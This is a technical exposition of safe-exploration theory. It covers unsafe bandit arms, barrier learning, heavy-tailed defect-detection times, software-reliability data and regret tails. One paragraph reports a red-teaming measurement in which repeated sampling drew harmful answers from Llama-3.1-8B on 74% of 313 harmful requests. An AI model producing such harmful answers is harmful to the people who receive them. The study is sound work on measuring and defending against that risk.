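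The same argument gives a deadline in rounds for the whole set. In each round, an unsafe arm on the list has a chance of at least λ/K of being pulled, so the mean of 1/√L shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − λ(1 − ρ)/K. The chance that any of the M unsafe arms survives t rounds is then at most

M α^(−1/2) (1 − λ(1 − ρ)/K)^t.

With ten unsafe arms among 1,000, this gives a deadline of 3.81 million rounds for δ equal to one in a million. The area under the same curve, capped at 1, bounds the mean at 1.04 million rounds, which is tighter than the 1.77 million bound.

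Stopping times for tests of this family often, but not always, have exponential tails. Perng's *Some Extensions of a Theorem of Stein on Cumulative Sums* starts from Stein's result that the time a running total of independent, identically distributed steps takes to leave any band around zero has an exponential tail, unless the steps are always zero. Wijsman's *Exponentially Bounded Stopping Time of Sequential Probability Ratio Tests for Composite Hypotheses* (1971) calls a data distribution "obstructive" if the test's stopping time does not have an exponential tail under it. In one test of the spread of normal data, the only obstructive distributions put half the probability on each of two points a certain distance apart.

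Stein's result concerns a two-sided rule, which also stops when the total falls far enough. A one-sided test doesn't, and this matters for arms with damage probabilities between μ − ε and μ. Castellano and colleagues say only that the test is inconclusive for these arms. In the example, the player takes between 525 and 646 pulls on average to discard an arm with a damage probability of 8%. At 7.24%, the score drifts neither up nor down, so the expected wait is infinite, as it is for the random walker. Below that level, the player may never discard the arm. These arms count as safe under the limit of 10%, so keeping them doesn't violate the guarantee. But a designer who is uneasy about an 8% arm needs to lower μ, because the bounds don't cover that arm.

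### When the damage comes later

A pull of a slot machine does its damage at once, but a robot that turns toward a wall may not hit it for several steps, by which time no action can prevent the collision. The standard model for such cases is a *Markov decision process*, in which an agent moves between states and the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. In *Assured RL*, Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) proposed adding a damage signal to this model and gave an algorithm for learning a *barrier*, a record of which actions are unsafe in which states.

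The 2021 paper proves a time bound for one version of the algorithm. The learner starts with every state–action pair unmarked. It repeatedly picks an unmarked pair at random, tries it, and marks it unsafe in two cases: if damage occurs, or if every action in the next state already has a mark. Knowledge of danger spreads backward in this way, from the collision to the turn that made it unavoidable. The *lag*, L, is the largest number of steps this can take. If there are N pairs, and every possible transition has a probability of at least p, the theorem states that

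E[T] ≤ (L + 1)(N/p) log(N + 1).

Corollary 3 multiplies this bound on the mean by 1 + log(1/δ) to give a deadline that is missed with probability at most δ. The mean bound again uses log N in place of the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N, which is larger, so a careful user should replace log N with 1 + log N. For 28,224 pairs, a lag of 5 and a smallest transition probability of 0.1, the corrected mean bound is 19 million trials. The deadline for a one-in-a-million chance of missing it is 282 million trials. Castellano and colleagues call their bound loose.

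The theorem defines p through the transitions between states, but the proof also uses p as a lower limit on the chance of damage. If an action always leads to the same next state but does damage once in a million tries, its transition probability is 1, and the stated bound would be far too short. The theorem also assumes that the learner can try any state-action pair at any time. A simulator allows this, but a real robot has to travel to a state before it can test an action there.

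Castellano and colleagues point out that their method needs far fewer trials than learning a nearly optimal policy, but the two tasks have different targets. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes between learners that may return a policy with small violations and learners that must return one with none. It finds that when small violations are allowed, learning with safety constraints is as easy as learning without them. A learner allowed small violations can ignore an extremely rare hazard, but a barrier learner has to find it, and the time this takes grows as 1/p.

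Some papers from 2026 include the probability in the guarantee. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an algorithm that may run unsafe policies during an initial estimation phase but, with probability at least 1 − δ, keeps its total violation below a limit that doesn't grow with the number of episodes. *Safety by Design* (2026) treats a bandit problem in which the cost incurred in each round, rather than its expected value, must stay below a threshold with high probability. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) considers an action that meets its immediate cost limit but has one possible next state with no safe way onward. It proves a lower bound on the delay for any rule that eliminates such actions with a given error probability.

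### The simulations

The 2020 paper contains the only experiment in the two papers that shows a distribution of testing times. Castellano and colleagues simulated 1,000 machines with failure rates spread evenly between 0 and 20%, used a limit of 10%, and plotted each unsafe machine's testing time. With α = 0.1, their bound on the mean was about 112 pulls. The average testing time was below this bound, but a small number of machines exceeded it.

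Averaged over failure rates between 10% and 20%, the tail bound gives less than a one-in-1,000 chance that an unsafe machine lasts beyond 1,000 pulls, so of the roughly 500 unsafe machines, fewer than one is expected to last that long. Most of that risk comes from machines with failure rates just above the limit.

In the 2021 paper, Castellano and colleagues used a similar set of arms to measure how α and ε affect total exposure and the share of safe arms kept. They averaged each point over 16 runs, which are enough to show the trade-off but give almost no information about delays with a probability of one in a thousand or less.

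Their other experiment puts a simulated robot in a square room with an obstacle in the middle. The robot first learned a barrier over two million episodes, each of which ended after 100 steps or at the first collision. A second learning algorithm then used the barrier to find a route to a goal. It reached the goal in all 100 test runs, while a standard learner without a barrier reached it in 49, whether it trained for 20,000 or 50,000 episodes. The barrier clearly helps with the second task, but the comparison doesn't count the collisions in the two million earlier episodes, which are the exposure the theorem is about. The time bound also doesn't strictly apply to this experiment, because the robot moved through the room in ordinary episodes instead of trying arbitrary pairs.

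### Assumptions to check

Before relying on a theorem of this kind, a reader should check four assumptions against the real system.

1. *A known floor.* Under Algorithm 1, the player doesn't need to know μ_low, but the deadline depends on it. If one unsafe arm does damage once in 1,000 pulls instead of once in 100, it has about a 20% chance of surviving the 1.61-million-round deadline. The relaxed rule replaces the floor with a choice, because the designer decides which damage rate to tolerate.

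2. *Independent trials.* Agrawal and colleagues name this as a main limitation of their own results, and the bounds above need it too. Suppose a tester runs a software agent on 200 tasks, 50 times each, and the agent always does the same thing on the same task. A fault that affects 1% of tasks has a 13% chance of escaping all 10,000 runs, because they amount to only 200 trials. With 10,000 independent trials the chance would be practically zero.

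3. *A visible damage signal.* The player must see every damage at once. If people notice only one damage in ten, detection takes ten times as long, and the ten unsafe arms do about 100 damages instead of ten. False alarms are a problem for Algorithm 1 as well. If a sensor wrongly reports damage once in 10,000 pulls, the player will have discarded about 3% of the safe arms after 291,000 rounds, and will eventually discard them all.

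4. *Survivable damage.* The player learns that an arm is unsafe only by suffering damage from it, at least once under Algorithm 1 and at least five times under the relaxed rule in the example. If a single damage is a catastrophe, a short detection time is no comfort. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with two actions, one with unlimited gains and the other with unlimited losses. An agent that can't tell them apart in advance can only guess. The simplest way out is to give the agent the exact safety constraint beforehand, but in practice nobody may know it.

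## Defects that differ in how easily they are found

The deadlines for Algorithm 1 depend on a detection floor, which is often unknown. Each defect may still have a constant chance of discovery on every trial, which gives its detection time an exponential tail, but the chances differ between defects and some may be close to zero. Detection times across a pool of such defects can have a heavy tail, and even an infinite mean, although each defect's own mean detection time is finite.

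### Mixing constant rates

Let N be the number of trials needed to detect a defect. A defect with detection rate p stays hidden for n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. For a defect picked at random from a pool, the tail probability P(N > n) is the average of (1 − p)^n over the distribution of p in the pool. The same calculation works for a single defect whose rate is unknown, but the distribution of p then describes someone's beliefs about that rate.

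The *beta distribution* is a convenient model for p because it covers the range from 0 to 1 and makes the average easy to compute. Its density is proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1), where a and b are positive constants. Multiplying this by (1 − p)^n only replaces b with b + n, so

P(N > n) = B(a, b + n)/B(a, b),

where B(a, b) is the area under p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1) between 0 and 1. For large n the result is close to a constant times n^(−a), which is a heavy tail.

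The exponent depends only on how many defects have rates near zero. After n trials, testers have found nearly all the defects with rates well above 1/n and hardly any with rates well below it. The defects that remain are roughly those with rates under 1/n, and their share of the original defects is proportional to (1/n)^a. The mean is therefore finite only if a is above 1, and the variance only if a is above 2.

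Take Beta(2, 1), which has density 2p. Most of these defects are easy to find, and the average rate is two in three. The formula gives

P(N > n) = 2/((n + 1)(n + 2)).

Each term equals 2/(n + 1) − 2/(n + 2), so in the sum from n = 0 everything cancels except the first 2, and the mean is 2 trials. The variance is infinite because it depends on the sum of n × P(N > n), whose terms fall only as 2/n. A defect has about a two-in-a-million chance of lasting beyond 1,000 trials. If every defect had a rate of one half, the mean would also be 2 trials, but that chance would be about one in 10^301.

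Knowing the average detection rate doesn't help much either. Here are four pools in which it is 10%:

| | All at 10% | Beta(2, 18) | Beta(1, 9) | Beta(0.5, 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean detection time (trials) | 10 | 19 | infinite | infinite |
| P(N > 100) | 0.00003 | 0.024 | 0.083 | 0.20 |
| P(N > 1000) | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 0.0003 | 0.009 | 0.065 |

If each defect has its own detection rate p, the mean detection time across defects is the average of 1/p. A few very small rates can make that average very large while barely changing the average of p.

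### A finite mean for each machine and an infinite mean for the pool

The 2020 simulation of failing machines used failure rates spread evenly between 0 and 20%, with a limit of 10%. Suppose instead that any failure rate above zero counts as unsafe, as in the strict version that Castellano and colleagues treat. Averaging (1 − p)^n over the range gives

P(N > n) = 5(1 − 0.8^(n+1))/(n + 1),

which is practically 5/n after a few dozen trials. Out of 1,000 machines, about 50 will not have failed after 100 trials each, and about five will not have failed after 1,000. The mean is the sum of these tail probabilities, and a sum of terms like 5/n grows without limit. So the expected detection time is infinite for a machine drawn at random, although a machine with any particular rate p lasts 1/p trials on average.

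This doesn't contradict the theorem that bounds expected exposure by the sum of 1/μ_a, because the theorem concerns a fixed list of machines. If 1,000 machines have rates of 0.02%, 0.04% and so on up to 20%, the sum is 5,000 × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/1,000), or about 37,400 trials. That averages 37 trials per machine, but the 24 machines with the lowest rates account for half of the total. If a million machines have rates evenly spaced between 0 and 20%, the average is 72 trials. It keeps rising as the list grows, because a longer list contains smaller rates.

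The mean is finite again if we assume a floor on the detection rate, but it is a poor guide to where that floor is. If the rates are spread evenly between 0.1% and 20%, the mean is 27 trials, and the chance of a longer delay falls to one in a million after about 6,600 trials. Lowering the floor from one in a thousand to one in a million raises the mean only to 61 trials, but the chance of a longer delay then takes 1.3 million trials to fall to the same level. A modest number of detections might not be enough to tell the two means apart.

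### Why the detection rate falls

In continuous time, the matching calculation mixes exponential waits. A defect with rate x is still undiscovered at time t with probability e^(−xt). Suppose that x follows a *gamma distribution*, whose density is proportional to x^(κ−1)e^(−x/λ). Multiplying by e^(−xt) only replaces 1/λ with 1/λ + t. The area under x^(κ−1)e^(−cx) is proportional to c^(−κ), so the ratio of the areas after and before the replacement is

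P(T > t) = (1 + λt)^(−κ).

Detection times follow a Lomax distribution when each defect has a constant detection rate and those rates vary across defects according to a gamma distribution. The Lomax detector with a mean of 100 days could therefore be finding each defect at a constant rate, if the gamma distribution of rates has shape 1.5 and an average of 3% a day.

The replacement also gives the detection rates of the defects that remain. At time t these rates still follow a gamma distribution with shape 1.5, but their average has fallen to 1.5/(50 + t) per day, which is the Lomax detector's detection rate. The average falls because easier defects tend to be found first, even though each remaining defect is as easy to find as before.

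The same thing happens with any mixture of constant rates. At time t, the detection rate of the pool is the average rate of the remaining defects, where a defect with rate x has weight e^(−xt). The derivative of this average is minus the weighted variance of those rates, so the detection rate falls as long as the remaining defects differ in how easily they are found.

A long period without discoveries may therefore mean that no defects remain, or that only hard-to-find ones do. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system contains one defect, and its detection time follows the Lomax distribution. After 1,000 days without a discovery, the chance that the defect exists has dropped to about 1%, but if it does exist, the expected further wait has grown from 100 days to 2,100. With the exponential detector, the chance would have dropped to 0.0045%, and the expected further wait would still be 100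 days.

If the detection rate is falling, extrapolating from the early discoveries will make the remaining delays look too short. The fall doesn't prove that some defects are harder to find than others, since testers who keep repeating the same tests will also find fewer and fewer.

### Aircraft air conditioners and IBM software

In 1963, Proschan found this problem in records of air-conditioning failures on jet aircraft. Minitab's teaching dataset *Air conditioner reliability data* has a similar design, in which an engineer records the time between repairs for units on 13 airplanes and returns each unit to service after fixing it. When Proschan pooled the times from different aircraft, the failure rate appeared to decrease, as if a unit became more reliable the longer it ran. He explained the decrease with a theorem that a mixture's failure rate never rises if the failure rate of each distribution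 in it never rises. Aircraft with constant but different failure rates are enough to produce the pattern.

Suppose half the recorded intervals come from aircraft whose units fail every 50 hours on average, and half from aircraft whose units fail every 200 hours. The pooled failure rate starts at 1.25% per hour. It falls to 0.57% among intervals that have lasted 200 hours, because 95% of those belong to the better aircraft. An engineer with only the pooled data might decide to leave old units alone and replace new ones, which would achieve nothing. Proschan suggested that decreasing failure rates in other fields might have the same cause.

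Software faults can differ from one another far more than aircraft do. Adams's 1984 study of faults in IBM software used a mixture model of this kind, in which each defect causes problems at random at its own rate. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that about one third of the faults in Adams's data each caused errors only about once every 5,000 years of execution. A tester who runs one copy of such a program continuously for ten years has a 0.2% chance of encountering a given one of these faults. If 10,000 customers run the program continuously, the fault causes about two errors a year among them, and the company may learn of it within months if customers report the errors.

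Littlewood and Strigini also report data from testing a command and control system, in which engineers fixed each fault as it appeared. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054 units. Testing time had grown almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold. They consistently saw the same diminishing returns in their other work, which they explain by the fact that faults that appear often get fixed early, and fixing the later ones improves the program less.

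Littlewood and Strigini (2000) point out in *Software Reliability and Dependability* that counting the remaining faults is not enough, because faults seem to vary enormously in how much they contribute to the failure rate. A program with 50 faults that each cause a failure once every 5,000 years fails once a century on average, while a program with one fault that causes a failure every month fails 1,200 times a century.

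Adams's evidence is old, and Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls the dataset tiny. Jones also notes that it is one of the few public datasets to record usage, which IBM knew because it charged customers by machine use. More recent datasets tend to count downloads, app installations or page views instead. Without usage data, a fault that went unnoticed for ten years in a popular program looks the same as one that went unnoticed for as long in a program nobody ran.

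Tests of language models record usage exactly, since each answer is one trial. When Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts each. If every request had the same chance of drawing a harmful answer, that chance would be about one in 7,400 per attempt, and a single attempt at each request would almost certainly have drawn no harmful answers. In fact, about five requests drew one when the model answered each request once. The comparison is rough, because those single answers didn't use random sampling, but it suggests that the requests differed widely. The other 26% may have had no chance of drawing a harmful answer, or a chance too small to show up in 10,000 attempts.

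### Do hard-to-find defects matter?

Defects with tiny detection rates are arguably harmless if a fault does harm only when it causes a visible error and the first such error leads to a repair. Under those conditions, a fault that stays hidden for 5,000 years has done no harm in that time. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of fixing faults before they cause trouble comes from a small number of high-rate faults, which appear early. For most of the others, a typical user did better to wait for a problem, because fixes cost money to prepare and install and can introduce new errors.

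If testers run a program for time t and correctly fix every fault that appears, a fault that causes failures at rate x is still there with probability e^(−xt). It therefore contributes xe^(−xt) to the program's expected failure rate. This contribution is largest when x = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et), with e about 2.718. After 1,000 days of testing, a program that started with 100 faults, whatever their rates, has an expected failure rate of at most 100/(2.718 × 1,000), or about 3.7% per day. Very easy faults add little to this rate because testing has almost certainly removed them, and very hard ones add little because they rarely cause a failure.

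This bound limits how often the program fails, not how long a fault remains. It is reassuring when failures are tolerable and visible. It doesn't apply when a fault does harm on every run and only its discovery is rare, as when a fault corrupts a record a day until an auditor checks the right file. It also provides little reassurance if a single failure would be a disaster or if operating conditions change. A fault that needs a rare combination of inputs may have a tiny failure rate in testing and a large one after a new customer uses the program differently.

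### Conditions just over the limit

When some damage is acceptable, an unsafe arm can be hard to detect because its damage probability is only slightly above the limit. Let Δ be the difference. Over n pulls, the arm causes about nΔ more damage events than an arm exactly at the limit, but random variation in the count grows as √n. The excess is detectable only when nΔ is larger than a multiple of √n, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² pulls. Halving Δ therefore makes detection take about four times as long.

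The lower bound of Agrawal and colleagues quantifies this. Suppose the limit is 10%, and a test must eventually discard every arm above it but have at most a 5% chance of ever discarding an arm at or below it. The bound is then log(20) divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the unsafe arm and an arm at the limit.

| Damage probability of the arm | Least possible average number of pulls | Expected damages in excess of 10% |
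|---|---|---|
| 15% | 245 | 12 |
| 11% | 5,550 | 55 |
| 10.1% | 541,000 | 541 |

The last column shows that an arm just over the limit can do the most excess damage. Each pull of the 10.1% arm adds on average only a thousandth of a damage to what the limit allows, but the arm stays in use so long that its total excess is the largest of the three. The excess per pull is Δ and the number of pulls is at least of order 1/Δ², so the total is at least of order 1/Δ. The arm's working life limits this total. If each arm is used for at most 10,000 pulls, the worst gap is about 0.7 percentage points, with an excess of about 70 damages. An arm closer to the limit may escape detection, but it does less excess damage over its working life.

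No test can achieve the order 1/Δ² across all small gaps. In 1964 Farrell proved that a test that has to work for every gap needs an average of order (1/Δ²) log log(1/Δ) pulls as Δ goes to zero. The extra factor arises because the tester doesn't know the gap in advance, and so has to be ready to stop after a hundred pulls, ten thousand or a million. Each of these time scales is another opportunity to discard a safe arm by mistake. The number of time scales up to 1/Δ² grows as log(1/Δ). The tester has to split the 5% error allowance among them, so the evidence required at each one grows as the logarithm of their number, which is log log(1/Δ).

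Farrell's result covered single-parameter families of distributions. Agrawal and colleagues extend it to much wider classes, including arbitrary data between 0 and 1. They consider a series of shrinking gaps whose distributions approach a single boundary distribution, and give each gap its own time window. If a test beat Farrell's order at too many of these gaps, its chances of discarding a safe arm in the different windows would add up to more than the error allowance. A test can still be faster at a sparse set of gaps. The factor also disappears in some artificial problems. In one of their examples, the first observation identifies the only possible safe and unsafe distributions, so the tester immediately knows the gap.

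The factor hardly matters for planning, because it grows only from about 1.5 to 2.6 as the gap shrinks from 0.01 to one in a million, while 1/Δ² grows a hundred millionfold. Robbins and Siegmund published a test in 1974 that attains Farrell's order for normally distributed data.

The tail of the detection time across a pool of unsafe conditions depends on how many of them have a very small gap Δ. Suppose the density of Δ near zero is proportional to Δ^(k−1), and detection takes about c/Δ² trials for some constant c. The conditions still undiscovered after n trials are then roughly those with Δ below √(c/n). Their share of the pool is proportional to n^(−k/2), so the tail exponent is k/2. The log log factor changes this only slightly. The mean detection time is finite only if k is above 2, and its variance only if k is above 4.

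This condition is hard to meet. If unsafe damage probabilities are spread evenly from 10% to 20%, they are as common just above the 10% limit as anywhere else in the range, so k is 1. The tail then falls as 1/√n, as slowly as for the random walker. An arm in the middle of the range needs at least 245 pulls on average, but one unsafe arm in a hundred lies within 0.1 percentage points of the limit and needs an average of at least 541,000. Even if the density of arms falls linearly to zero at the limit, k is only 2 and the mean is still infinite.

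The heavy tail comes from the variety of gaps, since a good test takes a fairly predictable time at any one gap. Deep and Agrawal (2026), in *Beyond First-order Asymptotics in Sequential Mean Testing*, study a test of whether the mean of data between 0 and 1 equals a target. They prove that, for a fixed distribution with a different mean, the distribution of the stopping time approaches a bell curve as the allowed error α shrinks. For small gaps, their variance formula gives a standard deviation of about √(2/log(1/α)) times the mean stopping time, or 38% of it when α is one in a million. This ratio hardly depends on the gap Δ, although the mean stopping time grows as 1/Δ².

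### What slack buys

The relaxed rule of Castellano and colleagues avoids these delays because its alternative hypothesis is μ − ε, where μ is the limit and ε is the slack. Even an arm just above the limit is therefore at least ε away from the alternative. With a limit of 10% and a slack of 5 percentage points, an arm at 10.1% lasts at most about 179 pulls on average, instead of at least 541,000. The same exponential tail bound also holds for every unsafe arm, and therefore for a pool of them, however many lie close to the limit.

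The drawback is that the player may discard safe arms, because the test is inconclusive for damage probabilities between μ − ε and μ. If damage probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 20%, a slack ε of 5 percentage points means that half of the safe arms are not guaranteed to be kept. A slack of 1 point reduces that share to a tenth but makes testing much longer.

If safe arms are plentiful, losing some that do damage on 8% or 9% of pulls may matter little, particularly if the 10% limit was a matter of judgment. If only a few arms are safe, the player may lose the only useful one. The designer could protect safe arms by putting the slack above the limit instead, comparing 15% with 10%. An arm at or below 10% would then have at most a 5% chance of ever being discarded, but an 11% arm, which is unsafe, might stay in use forever.

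## Learning algorithms that are good on average and sometimes very slow

Long delays can also occur even when every defect is easy to find. Many learning algorithms use the results so far to decide what to try next. A few unlucky early results can stop such an algorithm from collecting the data that would correct its mistake.

Suppose a team tests a software agent on two kinds of task. The agent fails on 5% of tasks of the first kind and 4% of the second, and the team wants to find as many failures as it can. It treats the two kinds as arms, counts each failure found as a reward of 1, and chooses each test with KL-UCB, a standard bandit algorithm. For each arm, KL-UCB calculates the highest average reward still compatible with the arm's record, and it pulls the arm with the highest value. At round t, for an arm with an average reward of m after n pulls, this value is the largest z for which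 n × kl(m, z) ≤ log t. The value rises while the arm is not pulled, so the algorithm always comes back to it, but the rise is very slow because log t grows slowly.

If tests of the first kind find nothing at the start, the team will mostly run tests of the second kind. If the first kind keeps finding nothing, the team will have run only about 330 tests of it by round one million. The chance that all 330 find nothing is 0.95^330, or 45 in a billion. A team that alternated between the two kinds would have run 330 tests of the first kind by round 660. In the long run, the chance that KL-UCB has found no failure of the first kind by round t falls roughly as t^(−1.26), which is a heavy tail even though one in 20 tests of that kind would reveal the problem.

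### Regret and exposure

Researchers usually judge bandit algorithms by their *regret*, which is the reward lost by not pulling the best arm every time. If arm i's average reward is Δ_i below the best arm's, and the algorithm pulls it N_i times in T rounds, the regret is the sum of Δ_i × N_i over all arms. In the example, each test of the second kind adds 0.01 to the regret, because it finds 0.01 fewer failures on average.

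Regret and exposure to unsafe actions both count pulls that a fully informed player would avoid. But regret only compares arms with one another, so a player who always pulls the least harmful arm has no regret even if every arm is unsafe. Regret also doesn't end at a moment of detection, because a good algorithm occasionally returns to inferior arms and its expected regret grows forever.

The two also differ in how mistakes get corrected. Castellano and colleagues' rules evaluate an unsafe arm by its own record, so every pull of that arm adds evidence against it. An algorithm stuck on an inferior arm may already have an accurate estimate of that arm but lack data about the better one, which it isn't pulling. Results about regret are therefore most relevant to safety when an algorithm chooses between actions by comparing them or directs tests toward whatever has produced failures so far.

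### A tail close to 1/x

In 1985 Lai and Robbins proved a lower bound on expected regret. Any algorithm that does reasonably well on every problem in a family must, over T rounds, pull each inferior arm at least about (log T)/kl times on average, where kl is the divergence between that arm and the best one. KL-UCB and Thompson sampling both achieve this minimum. Thompson sampling pulls each arm with the probability that it is the best, given the data so far.

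Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, prove that this efficiency comes with a very heavy tail. For many families of continuous rewards, including normally distributed rewards with a known variance, any algorithm that achieves the minimum has

P(regret > x) ≈ 1/x

for x from any small power of T up to a fixed fraction of T. The sign ≈ means that the ratio of the logarithms of the two sides approaches 1 as T grows, so the theorem gives the exponent but not the constant. It applies to every problem in such a family, including easy ones.

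Markov's inequality gives a bound close to the actual probability here. Expected regret is of order log T, so the chance of losing a fixed fraction of all T rounds is at most of order (log T)/T, and the actual chance is about 1/T. By contrast, Markov's bound for the exponential detector at 1,000 days was 2,200 times too high.

The tail falls roughly as 1/x, which is about as heavy as logarithmic expected regret allows, because the sum of 1/x for x from 1 to T is about log T. If the tail fell as x^(−0.9), average regret would grow as T^0.1, which eventually exceeds any multiple of log T. Small average regret also doesn't limit average harm if harm rises faster than regret. Fan and Glynn show, for example, that mean squared regret grows at least almost as fast as T.

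### How a few bad draws cause a long delay

The proof uses a *change of measure*, which compares the real problem with an imaginary one in which the best arm really is bad. With two arms, it goes as follows.

1. In the real problem, arm 1 has the higher mean, μ₁, and arm 2 has mean μ₂. In the imaginary problem, arm 2 is the same, but arm 1 has a mean m that is below μ₂.
2. An efficient algorithm does well in the imaginary problem too. There it pulls arm 1 only about log T/kl(m, μ₂) times and spends nearly all its rounds on arm 2.
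3. A typical record from the imaginary problem could also arise in the real one, but it is less likely there. Each pull of arm 1 reduces its probability by a factor of about e^(−kl(m, μ₁)). Pulls of arm 2 make no difference, because arm 2 is the same in both problems.
4. Multiplying these factors gives T^(−kl(m, μ₁)/kl(m, μ₂)). In the real problem, the algorithm therefore spends nearly all its rounds on the inferior arm with at least roughly this probability.
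5. The argument works for every m below μ₂, so the best bound comes from the m that makes the ratio of divergences smallest. For normal rewards with equal variances, the ratio is (μ₁ − m)²/(μ₂ − m)², which approaches 1 as m falls. With means of 0.1 and 0, setting m to −1 gives an exponent of 1.21, and setting it to −3 gives 1.07.

Markov's inequality gives the matching upper bound. The less often an algorithm pulls an arm that looks bad, the less bad luck it takes for a good arm to look bad for the whole run.

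A single bad reward can make KL-UCB neglect the best arm for a long time. Suppose the rewards are normal with variance 1 and the arms' means are 0.1 and 0. If the best arm's first reward is −4, KL-UCB won't pull that arm again for at least about 3,000 rounds. If the first reward is −5, the wait is at least 268,000 rounds. The chance of a first reward of −4 or lower is about 2 in 100,000, and the chance of −5 or lower is 1.7 in 10 million. So the wait grows 90-fold while its probability falls about 120-fold, which is already close to a 1/x tail.

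Good luck on the inferior arm is a much less likely cause of a long delay. To keep the algorithm on that arm for most of T rounds, its rewards would have to stay too high on average over a number of pulls proportional to T, and the chance of this falls exponentially in T. Bad luck on the best arm can cause the same delay with only about log T bad rewards. Fan and Glynn also prove that in runs with very large regret, the inferior arm's average reward is close to its true mean. Someone who checked only the record of the arm in use would see nothing wrong, because the misleading data are in the best arm's short record.

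With more than two arms, the second-best arm determines the tail. The algorithm settles on the third-best arm only if both better arms return unusually low rewards, so the chance of pulling it more than x times falls as about 1/x² in these families.

### Rewards that make the tail lighter

The exponent is above 1 for some kinds of reward. If each pull either succeeds or fails, the worst record is an unbroken run of failures, which is less likely for the better arm by a fixed factor per pull. When the success rates are p₁ and p₂, with p₁ higher, the exponent for KL-UCB is log(1 − p₁)/log(1 − p₂). For the team looking for failures at rates of 5% and 4%, the exponent is 1.26. If the rates were 5% and 1%, it would be 5.1, and a very long delay would be far less likely. The exponent approaches 1 as the two rates get closer together.

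These results assume that the algorithm is given the family of reward distributions and has to learn only the mean. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, extend the upper bounds to a version of KL-UCB that instead needs only a fixed range for the rewards, or a known limit on one of their moments. They show that both of these broad classes of distributions lack discrimination equivalence, Fan and Glynn's term for the property behind the exact 1/x tail.

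In one of their examples, the best arm pays exactly 1 every time. That arm can't have an unlucky start, so the change-of-measure argument gives no lower bound on the chance of a long delay. For rewards that take finitely many values, Panda and Agrawal prove an upper bound that matches the lower bound, so the exact exponent is known. A claim that every efficient learning algorithm has a 1/x tail would therefore be too strong. The exponent for a given system depends on which rewards are possible and how close the arms are.

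### When the model is slightly wrong

A small error in the algorithm's assumptions can make the tail heavier than 1/x, and then even the average is no longer good. Suppose KL-UCB assumes normal rewards with variance σ², but their true variance is σ₀². Fan and Glynn show that with two arms, the tail exponent becomes σ²/σ₀². If the assumed variance is 1 and the true variance is 1.5, the exponent is 0.67, and the expected number of pulls of the inferior arm grows at least about as fast as T^(1/3) instead of log T. This happens because misleadingly low rewards from the better arm are more common than the algorithm assumes, but it waits just as long before trying that arm again.

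Correlation between successive rewards has a similar effect, because low rewards then tend to come in streaks. Suppose each reward carries over a fraction β of the previous reward from the same arm, and the algorithm uses the correct variance but assumes the rewards are independent. The exponent is then at most (1 − β)/(1 + β), which is one third when β is 0.5.

Fan and Glynn also calculate exponents for arms that succeed or fail, where the best arm succeeds 80% of the time and the second-best 70%. With independent pulls, the exponent is 1.34. If the best arm instead succeeds 87.5% of the time after a success and 50% of the time after a failure, its overall success rate is still 80%, but the exponent falls to 0.58.

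Fan and Glynn checked these predictions in simulations with two arms. In one set, the means were 0.1 and 0, KL-UCB assumed a variance of 1, and the true variance ranged from 1 to 4. They measured how often the inferior arm received at least 80% of the pulls. As T grew, the exponents approached the predicted values, which run from 1 down to 0.25. In another set, the variance was correct but β ranged from 0 to 0.9, and the exponents came close to (1 − β)/(1 + β), although the theorem proves only that they can't be larger. Other simulations paired an arm with a 40% success rate with arms at 47.5%, 50% and 52.5%. The predicted exponents were 1.26, 1.36 and 1.46, and the simulation results were consistent with them within 10,000 rounds.

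The heavy tail therefore appears at realistic run lengths. But a deadline guarantee also requires the constant, which the exponent doesn't determine.

### The price of a lighter tail

An algorithm can reduce this risk by trying apparently bad arms more often. Fan and Glynn modify KL-UCB by dividing the divergence by 1 + b, which makes it explore 1 + b times as much. The tail exponent is then at least 1 + b, so for normal rewards the tail falls as about x^(−(1+b)). In simulations with b set to 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the exponents matched the predictions.

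However, expected regret is also multiplied by 1 + b. For two normal arms with variance 1 and means 0.1 apart, the minimum expected number of pulls of the inferior arm over a million rounds is about 2,760. Setting b = 1 doubles this to about 5,530, but it reduces the chance of spending most of the run on the inferior arm from on the order of one in a million to on the order of one in a trillion, ignoring constants. Fan and Glynn prove that no algorithm can achieve this exponent on every problem in the family with lower expected regret.

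The extra exploration also protects against modeling errors. With b = 1, expected regret stays logarithmic even if the true variance is twice what the algorithm assumes. In simulations with correlated rewards, Fan and Glynn chose b to offset the correlation and restored an exponent of about 1.1. For β = 0.45, this meant exploring 2.9 times as much.

However large b is, the tail remains a power law. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) works out how much expected regret an algorithm must accept to get a lighter tail. It considers algorithms whose expected regret on any fixed problem grows no faster than about T^β, where β is now a number between 0 and 1, unrelated to correlation. If the algorithm knows the number of rounds T in advance, the lowest achievable probability of a regret above x is roughly e^(−T^β). If it doesn't know T, the lowest is roughly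 e^(−x^β). Both formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

With β = 1/2 and T = 10,000, for example, expected regret is of order 100. The chance of a regret above 1,000 is of order e^(−100) if the algorithm is given T in advance and e^(−32) if it isn't. The second probability is larger because an algorithm without T has to perform well at every possible stopping point. By round 1,000 it can have pulled an arm that looks bad only about 32 times, so about 32 unlucky pulls are enough to make a good arm look bad.

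An algorithm with a light tail can still achieve the best possible *worst-case* regret, which is of order √T when an adversary chooses the gap between the arms, but it has to give up logarithmic regret on each fixed problem. That may be a good exchange for a designer who worries about rare disasters, since logarithmic regret improves only the average.

### Algorithms that may never stop

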